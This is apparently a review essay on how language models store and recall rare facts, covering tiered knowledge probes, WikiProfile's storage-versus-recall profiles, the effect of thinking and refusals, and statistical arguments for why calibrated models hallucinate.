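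It is less certain that scores have a ceiling. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but their developers don't publish their sizes. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.85, so the other three may not have reached a limit.

At this level the effect of rarity becomes hard to see. Quality rose with the number of works on a topic in 37 of the 38 models and variants, with a median rank correlation of 0.55, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro the correlation was only 0.02. The same model scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, but each of those scores comes from at most ten references, and a correlation over all 24 topics is better evidence than two extremes. Smith and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the ceiling. Bunching scores together lowers a rank correlation only because small random errors can then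 change their order.

### What the rarest topic would take

The formula also gives the model size needed to reach a given quality. For a quality of 0.90 on climate change, it gives about 1.3 trillion parameters, which fits DeepSeek V4 Pro's score well. For the same quality on school dropout prevention in rural areas, the printed coefficients give about 33 trillion.

Smith and colleagues report approximately 50 trillion parameters for the rural topic. Rounding can't explain the difference, since coefficients that round to the printed ones give at most about 35 trillion. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the discrepancy. Changing the size coefficient by one standard error, with the other two fixed, gives anything from 18 trillion to 66 trillion. The largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters, so all these figures are long extrapolations. Even so, making models bigger appears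 to be a very expensive way to cover the rarest topics.

Narrow topics are also harder in this test because they have fewer correct answers. Only 32 works match the rural topic, so a model must recall almost a third of them to list ten distinct ones. For "energy", it can choose the ten it remembers best out of millions. The number of works therefore reflects both how much text a model could have learned from and how many correct answers exist. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this but don't separate the two. Partial credit for references on neighbouring topics probably reduces the disadvantage of having few correct answers.

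The study is also correlational. Larger models often have more or better training data, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from the data. The study covers only references in English, which other papers repeat in a standard format. Few other kinds of facts have that advantage, so the coefficients probably don't carry over to facts such as the dates of obscure battles.

### Sorting questions by the models that answer them

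In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li uses a fixed set of questions, so a model can't choose the facts it remembers best. Each of the seven tiers has 200 questions. Tier 3, for example, holds questions that Qwen 3 32B answers correctly but Qwen 2.5 7B, the next weaker reference model, does not. Tier 7 holds questions that all six reference models fail. Li dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, because this pattern suggests that a question is ambiguous.

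Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 2 the composer of the *Enigma Variations* and tier 5 the founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine. Tier 7 includes a question about where the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows. Some placements are odd. The year of the Battle of Hastings, one of the best-known dates in English history, is in tier 3, apparently because Qwen 2.5 7B got it wrong.

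The table shows how much accuracy rises in each tier for a tenfold increase in size among 93 open-weight models, along with the scores of four models.

| Tier | Weakest reference model that answers | Gain per tenfold size | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
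| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 | 51% | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 | 26% | 57% | 89% | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 | 3% | 22% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 | 1% | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | None | 2.2 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 20% |

The three open models grow about tenfold in size at each step, and the deepest tier in which they get at least half the questions right moves from 3 to 4 to 5. For GPT-5.5, it is tier 6.

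The gains are largest in the middle tiers because most models already answer the shallow questions and almost none can answer the deepest. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, but the curves rise at different sizes, so their average is nearly a straight line. Overall accuracy, the average of the seven tiers, rises by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size explains 91% of the variance.

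The 15.9-point gain is the average of the seven gains in the table, so it depends on the mix of questions. A test made only of tiers 3 to 5 would show a gain of about 27 points.

Larger models also make fewer false statements in this test. Li reports the fit under different penalties for wrong answers. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, the net score rises by 29.5 points per tenfold increase in model size. Accuracy rises by 15.9 points, so the share of wrong answers falls by about 13.6. Most of the extra correct answers therefore replace wrong ones, and abstention changes little on average.

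### How much of the pattern comes from the method

By the sorting rule, a reference model should get everything in its own tier right and everything in the next one wrong. In the published results, Kimi K2.5 drops from 92% in tier 5 to 21% in tier 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops from 94% in tier 6 to 11% in tier 7. Because the sorting creates these steep drops, they don't measure how knowledge declines from tier to tier. The sorting also isn't exact, since the lower scores should be zero. Other models tend to fail the same questions, so the sorting probably makes their curves look steeper too.

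The filter for inconsistent questions also favours the trend, because it removes cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one. Li also left out models that refused too often or whose recall had worsened in later training, which makes the fit tighter. Refitting the line with each model left out in turn hardly changes the result, but every refit uses the same sorted and filtered questions.

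SimpleQA provides a more independent check, because Li's reference models were not used to choose its questions. For ten open-weight models with published scores, size explains 90% of the variance in SimpleQA accuracy. The sample is small, but it suggests that the link between size and recall is real, even if the exact slope is not reliable.

The kind of question also changes with depth. General-knowledge questions written by a language model make up most of tiers 1 and 2 but none of tiers 5 to 7, because they seldom turn out to be hard. In those three deepest tiers, 43% of the questions ask for a computer scientist's research area and one paper, institution or other item connected with that person. A model that gets only the area right earns half a point. The decline from tier 2 to tier 5 therefore partly reflects a change of subject, from composers and chemistry to computer scientists and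 the founding years of institutions.

Tier 7 is especially hard to interpret. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 360 million parameters, declined almost none of the questions and scored 18%. GPT-5.5 scored only two points more, and it's very unlikely that the two models can recall similar numbers of these facts. Lucky guesses, and perhaps grading errors, must make up much of the small model's score. Nine of the tier 7 questions are also too easy, since more than a quarter of the models answered them correctly. A wrong answer key can also make a well-known fact look obscure and put it in the bottom tier.

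Li mainly wanted to use the line to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. In *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the first version of the analysis and found that its code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated otherwise. This helped small models most, because they more often give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Removing that step and 131 questions that looked ambiguous or wrong lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the estimates were unreliable and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

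Sturb and LawrenceC found no clear evidence in any of their checks that newer open models recall more than older ones of the same size. The checks involved allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and dropping the reference models. But a modest improvement would be easy to miss. In the revised paper, the 95% confidence interval for the trend across release dates extends up to 0.33 points a month, or about eight points over two years, which is as much as the gain from tripling a model's size.

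Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can be measured by total or active parameters. Among these models, total size explains 67% of the variance in Li's accuracy scores, and active size explains 41%. The reference study found a similar link with total size. The gap between 67% and 41% somewhat exaggerates the difference, since most of the models have similar active sizes, between about 10 and 40 billion parameters. When Sturb and LawrenceC compared how well each measure predicts the size of a model left out of the fit, the typical error was only 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

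### Refusals and thinking

In Li's test, refusals lowered the scores of the Claude Sonnet line even more than those of Claude Opus. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the tier 5 questions, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%.

The two studies give sharply different results for Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. It had the highest quality of any dense model in the reference study, where the prompt asked for ten references and forbade any commentary. Li tested two 405-billion-parameter versions, which declined more than 80% of the questions in tier 5. Based on their overall scores, Li's line would estimate their sizes at 22 billion and 58 billion parameters. The tasks differ, but how readily a model declines questions clearly matters as much here as a large difference in size.

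Refusals also complicate Li's comparison of 30 models with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. Li reports that thinking helps most in tiers 3 and 4 and has almost no effect in tier 7, and concludes that it helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply facts it never stored. In the individual models' scores, the gain peaks slightly deeper, in tier 5. The average gains are 2.7 points in tier 3, 4.7 in tier 4, 6.0 in tier 5, 2.1 in tier 6 and 0.5 in tier 7.

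Six models account for nearly all of the overall gain. The other 24 gained about 0.1 points on average, or 0.6 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lost 11 points. The refusal rates of all six on tier 5 questions also fell by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points when they could think, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from about 15% to 50%.

In the reference study, which gave models little room to refuse, thinking helped less consistently. It raised the quality of Qwen3 8B from 0.05 to 0.11, but lowered that of Qwen3 14B from 0.23 to 0.17 and of Qwen3 32B from 0.29 to 0.21. Smith and colleagues ran the thinking versions with different sampling settings, which may explain some of the difference.

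Still, most of the extra answers that came with thinking in Li's test were correct. In tier 5, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 25% correct and 1% wrong without thinking to 71% correct and 6% wrong with it. The model must already have stored many of these facts in some form. Thinking may have helped it retrieve them, or may have made it less likely to withhold answers it could already have produced.

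## Whether rare facts are absent or only hard to recall

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rare subject, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Both failures lower accuracy equally, but they have different remedies. Fixing a missing fact requires a larger model or more training text, while the model may be able to recall a stored fact if it thinks longer or is trained further to improve retrieval.

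### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge language models store by using biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, so they could count the information in the biographies in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, one of 300 universities about 8, and a whole biography roughly 50.

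They trained models only on these biographies and used each model's predictions to calculate how many bits it had stored. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and designs had stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 million parameters can hold about four million biographies. After only 100 exposures, the models had stored about 1 bit per parameter.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how far a trained model could compress random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Its GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other estimates are lower, at 0.5 to 1 bit in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) and about 0.8 in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). The figure evidently depends on the material, the training and the method of counting. The studies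 agree more closely that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, and that this is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. A model with a trillion parameters could store over a hundred times as much, so the largest models probably have enough space for Wikipedia. But they also need parameters for dozens of languages, computer code and much else, and few facts get the 1,000 exposures in training that the capacity estimate assumes.

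Junk text also takes up some of a model's capacity. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even after seeing each fact 1,000 times, they stored less than models trained without junk did after 100.

Lu and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize Wikidata, a large database. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews their estimate, which was based on 50 to 200 passes through the data. Recall kept improving up to 1,000 passes, so a smaller model might be able to memorize Wikidata with longer training.

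### Why a model may never learn a rare fact

Each time a fact appears in training, the model becomes a little more likely to produce it, but this gain fades as the model trains on other text. According to *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), if a fact appears too rarely, each gain fades before the next, so the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. The evidence for this frequency threshold is indirect, because it is extrapolated from measured rates of forgetting. But Gottesman and colleagues observed their small models learning and forgetting facts throughout training.

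A model may fail to recall a fact even after training on it thousands of times if the fact is a small part of the training text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. The threshold lay between these two shares, and longer training barely helped below it. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

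Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces prediction errors most. Common patterns in web text help with far more predictions than one person's birth city, so they take priority. A larger model has capacity left for the biographies, which is why the threshold falls as models grow. Leading models are far larger, so the thresholds of 30% to 40% don't apply to them, but the competition for capacity probably does.

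Further training doesn't easily fill gaps in a model's knowledge of rare facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the training of existing models and found that gains on rare entities were small and short-lived. There were also several rare entities that no model ever learned.

Low-precision arithmetic can also stop a model from recalling facts it has learned. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that models trained with four-bit numbers needed about 1.5 times as many exposures per fact on natural text as models trained with sixteen-bit numbers. Running the four-bit models with sixteen-bit arithmetic, without retraining them, reduced the factor to 1.3. Some of the facts that seemed to be missing were therefore present, but rounding errors had kept the models from producing them.

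### When a common fact crowds out a rare one

A related common fact can also keep a model from recalling a rare one, an effect called knowledge overshadowing. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The association between the country and its leader is so strong that the word "singer" has little effect on the answer.

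Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different endings. The common kind of statement appeared 2 to 100 times as often as the rare kind. The researchers measured how often a model wrongly gave the common ending to the rare prompt, and divided that by how often it correctly gave the common ending to the common prompt. If those rates were 45% and 90%, the ratio would be 0.5. The ratio rose linearly with the logarithm of how many times as often the common statement appeared.

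It also rose with model size, as the error rate did in an earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). These results may be compatible with the strong evidence that larger models recall rarer facts, because the overshadowing experiments test only cases in which two statements are almost identical and one is much more common. A larger model could make more errors in such cases and still recall many more rare facts overall.

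Overshadowing could occur because the model never stored the rare fact separately, or because the common fact overrides it when the model answers. Zhang and colleagues' remedy supports the second explanation, at least in part. It compares the model's predictions with and without the distinctive words in the prompt, then gives more weight to answers that depend on those words. This improved results by 27.9% on their own test of overshadowed facts without further training, so the model must already have stored some of the facts it had been getting wrong.

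### WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to measure storage and recall separately. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, keeping those that looked hard to guess and had only one correct answer. They also used it to write the questions and check them with web search. They dropped a fact if any question about it failed the checks, which left 2,150 facts with ten questions each.

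One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two questions test whether the model has stored this. One gives the Wikipedia passage up to the bassist's name and asks the model to continue it, and the other gives the same passage followed by a question about the name. Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, and two ask the reverse, which band he formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

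Calderon and colleagues asked each of 13 models every question eight times. A model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, not counting partly correct answers and abstentions. It has "encoded" a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions without thinking. It "knows" a fact if it passes all four recall questions, which were tested both with and without thinking.

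These results give each fact one of five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it.
- **Recall failure:** it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** it has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** it has not encoded the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by working it out or guessing.

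The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
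| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 25–33% without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts.

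Rare facts followed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The recall gap is often wider in other frontier models.

Multiplying the encoding rate by the recall rate gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro could recall without thinking, which was about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, their share would have been only about 63%, so by these definitions storage explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap. Thinking raised the recall rate by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

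Small models do lack many of the facts. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that greater size improves storage but not necessarily recall, because recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the larger models. But this share can grow because a larger model has encoded more facts that it could fail to recall. Recall also improved a great deal with size. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and Gemma 3 27B about 47%.

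### Facts in reverse

Earlier research found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a problem known as the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows a milder version in leading models. GPT-5 answered both forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The gap didn't appear in the multiple-choice versions. Reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them.

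Multiple choice is a weak test of this, because a model can reach the answer by elimination. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options include Friends Again, which the question itself almost rules out. The improvement with thinking is better evidence, because the model has to produce the name itself.

### Whether completing a passage proves storage

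The comparison between storage and recall isn't quite fair, because a model needs to pass only one of two questions to show storage but all four to show recall. Suppose a model passes any question about a popular fact with probability 0.96 and any question about a rare fact with probability 0.89, whether or not it sees the passage. If the results were independent, it would count as having encoded 99.8% of the popular facts and 98.8% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones. These figures closely resemble the real pattern, even though this hypothetical model is as good at recall as at completing passages.

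Real results aren't independent, because a model that fails one question about a fact will often fail the others, so the true effect is smaller. GPT-5's results give a rough idea of its size. The model counted as knowing about 65% of the facts it had encoded, a shortfall of 35 points. Counting only the two forward questions roughly halves the shortfall, to 17 points, so a real gap remains. Comparing the same question with and without the passage would avoid most of this problem.

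The passages, which average 116 words, may also help a model guess, since they can narrow down a period, a country and a profession. Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text doesn't prove a model memorized it, since a model can add two numbers without having seen the sum. Similarly, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports word-for-word completions of texts whose exact wording was not in the training data.

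The finding about word-for-word completion matters more for privacy or copyright than for WikiProfile, because a model that learned about Paterson from a fan site rather than from Wikipedia has still stored the fact. The important question for WikiProfile is whether a model could guess the answer without having learned the fact. That seems very unlikely when the answer is a little-known bassist, but more plausible when it is a country or a year.

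Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter the candidate facts, and it rejected almost two thirds as unsuitable, for example because they were too easy to guess. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the required share of correct answers rose from half to 99%, so occasional lucky guesses can't explain the result, but confident guesses based on the context still could.

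Gemma 3 1B passed a passage question for only 14% of the facts, which is rough evidence that the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a frontier model is much better at using clues, so it could guess correctly more often. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would show how often it can infer a fact that it can't have stored.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on passages

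In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the correct answer. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers have more than one token. But the first token is also a clue, so some of the corrected answers may be guesses, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

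Sok and colleagues tried to separate knowledge from guessing by comparing a correct start with a wrong one for the same kind of answer, such as "P" and "L" for a host city. They chose starts to which the model had assigned about equal probability. In the four models they tested, the continuation was more confident after the correct start in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This suggests that the models had stored something about many of the answers, although the signal is modest.

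It was also rarely strong enough for a model to find the right answer on its own. When Llama 3.1 8B tried many possible first characters, it was usually most confident in its original wrong answer. Sok and colleagues took their questions from standard sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions and didn't sort them by rarity, so the result may not extend to the rarest subjects.

*Inside-Out* (2025) tested three models and found that scores based on their internal states ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than scores based on their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

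Perhaps the clearest evidence that some facts are only hard to recall comes from *Thinking to Recall*. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The repeated words contain no facts, so the extra correct answers must have come from information the model already had. The added tokens probably helped by giving the model more computation before it answered.

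Real thinking helped more, partly because models recall related facts along the way. Without thinking, the same model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also answered correctly with thinking turned off when the researchers supplied the list without the tenth king.

Recalling related facts can also mislead a model if some of them are false. On the SimpleQA questions, 41% of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, and 26% when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty explain some of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

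Reasoning models also don't make full use of thinking by default when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that they could recall more when told to think step by step, and that further training could teach them to do this better.

These results suggest that a model can store a fact more or less strongly. If it saw the fact only a few times in training, it may store it well enough to complete a detailed passage but not to answer a bare question. This would also follow from the superposition account, if the related details in a passage strengthen a weak signal. In Sok and colleagues' test, supplying the first token of the correct answer fixed about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked it below 1,000th.

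### Different kinds of rare facts

WikiProfile's rare facts aren't very rare. Even the least-viewed pages in the sample have an opening paragraph of at least 50 words, and other websites often copy Wikipedia's text. Developers also tend to favour Wikipedia when they choose training data. A fact may therefore appear many times in a model's training data even if hardly anyone reads its Wikipedia page.

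By contrast, a researcher with a few dozen citations may have her name in dozens of reference lists, but where she earned her doctorate may be recorded on only one or two web pages. If training requires anything like the repetition seen in the controlled experiments, most models will never have stored that fact.

If models had stored the facts in the deepest tier of Li's test but couldn't recall them, thinking should have helped, as it did with Wikipedia's rare facts. It made almost no difference. This suggests that the models lack most of the facts in that tier, although the doubts about its answer key and about refusals apply here too.

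The two explanations therefore probably apply at different depths. For facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, leading models' errors are mostly failures of recall, even allowing for the uneven tests. For facts that appear on only a handful of pages, it is more likely that the models never stored them, but the evidence is weaker because nobody knows how many of these facts the models have encoded.

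Researchers could test whether rare facts are absent or only hard to recall by building a version of WikiProfile from obscure sources. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) collects rare facts from text that data filters would usually remove, and links each fact to its source documents. Those documents could supply the passage questions, and passages about events after the models' training could measure guessing. If models completed the obscure passages only slightly more often than the later ones, the facts would be missing rather than hard to recall.

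## When a gap in knowledge becomes a false answer

A model that never stored a fact, or can't retrieve it, can still say that it doesn't know, so it gives a false answer only if it answers anyway. In tests by Robertson and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B accurately described the same number of subjects, but Llama falsely described 30% and Gemma 59%, because Llama declined far more often. However, a model that declines too readily is much less useful. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

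A single wording of a question can't always show whether a model lacks the fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asks each question in many wordings. When every wording fails, the paper separates confident wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. On other questions, the models were right under some wordings but not most. For these questions, the median share of 30 wordings that produced a correct answer was 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model, so a test with one wording would usually miss what the models knew.

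### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason why models produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. Their argument covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from learned rules as it can with arithmetic. One example is what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Another, from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), is the year *The Shining* came out.

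Suppose a model trains on a million true statements about people's lunches, and 300,000 of them describe a lunch that no other statement mentions. Good–Turing estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source describes a lunch the model has never seen. The estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 30%. When so many lunches have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all.

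A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen, so it must give about 30% of its probability to unseen lunches. But it can't distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from the plausible ones that never happened, which vastly outnumber them. About 30% of the statements it generates will therefore describe new lunches, and nearly all of those will be false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets:

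hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n

The singleton share is the 30% in the example, and n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. If there are 10 million true lunches and a trillion plausible false ones, the term before it is 0.003. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore produce falsehoods at least 29% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.10, the minimum falls to 19%.

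The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Test questions prompt the model for particular facts, so the singleton share doesn't predict a model's error rate on a test.

Developers can give up some calibration after pretraining, so the proof does not make hallucination inevitable. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) did this deliberately by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well, and hallucination fell. OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, also fit the argument. Further training reduced the model's hallucinations but made its confidence on a multiple-choice exam less accurate.

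The singleton argument explains only some of the errors on rare subjects. Most research papers appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. The storage experiments with invented biographies support this, since models often failed to recall facts that had appeared many times in training.

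### When a guess pays

Developers can train a model to decline to answer, but many of the tests they use to compare models report only accuracy, which rewards guessing. Developers who train for high scores on these tests therefore also train their models to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience partly in response.

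A penalty of k points for each wrong answer changes this. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − k(1 − q)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention scores 0, then an answer with probability q of being correct has a positive expected score when q(1 + k) > k. This means answering when q is above k / (1 + k), the threshold Wei and colleagues use.

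| Penalty k | Answering pays above | Expected score of an answer with a 40% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | +0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 |

The formula also gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of confidence. For a model to answer only when it is at least 95% sure, the penalty should be 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 points.

AA-Omniscience adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a partly correct one, so answering can raise the expected score even when the chance of being fully correct is below 50%. For example, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being partly correct and a 35% chance of being wrong gains 0.05 points on average.

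A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model accurately estimates its chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that estimates a 60% chance will answer. If the true chance is 40%, it loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

### Familiar names

Studies of models' internal activity suggest one way this judgement goes wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people. If it recognises the name, other internal activity suppresses this default. The model declined to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", an invented person. When the researchers switched on the activity that signals a known name, it answered that he played chess.

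A model can recognise a person's name without being able to recall the fact it was asked for. When researchers asked a model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model couldn't recall his papers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. A model declined questions about famous subjects when they strengthened its internal signal for unknown names, and made up details about subjects unfamiliar to it when they strengthened the signal for known names.

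These interventions are good evidence that recognition affects whether a model answers, at least in the models tested. They also suggest that half-familiar subjects could be especially risky, because a model may recognise the name but not recall the facts.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts answers from Llama 3 8B into correct answers, errors that draw on things the model associates with the subject, and other errors. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were association errors and 94% were other errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Errors were therefore about half as common for the most-viewed subjects, but the share of errors that were association errors rose from 1% to 29%. Association errors are harder to detect because the model's internal activity resembles its activity when it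 recalls a fact correctly.

Models may also tend to give famous names when they answer wrongly, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40% to 70% of the wrong names models gave were more popular than the correct name. That share would be about 50% if wrong and correct names were equally popular overall.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Models' confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the option they chose, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. An accuracy of 3% is far below chance, so the popular options must nearly always have been decoys, yet the models were about as confident in them as in their other choices. When "none of the above" was correct, the models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular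 name 34% of the time.

A common subject can also have obscure details. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested whether models could give the right code for a medical concept in SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary. The correlation between how often a concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models hallucinated its code was only −0.04. One likely reason is that the codes are long, arbitrary numbers that doctors seldom write next to the name of a disease, so a code may be very rare in text even when the name is common.

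### Do false answers peak at middling depth?

The wrong-answer share is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly multiplied by its conditional hallucination rate. As questions get deeper, the model fails more of them. If it also recognises fewer of the subjects, it may decline more often. Together, these changes could produce a peak in the middle, as in this invented example:

| Tier | Questions not answered correctly | Conditional rate, if it falls with depth | Wrong-answer share | Wrong-answer share if the rate stays at 60% |
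|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 24% | 48% |
| 5 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% | 57% |

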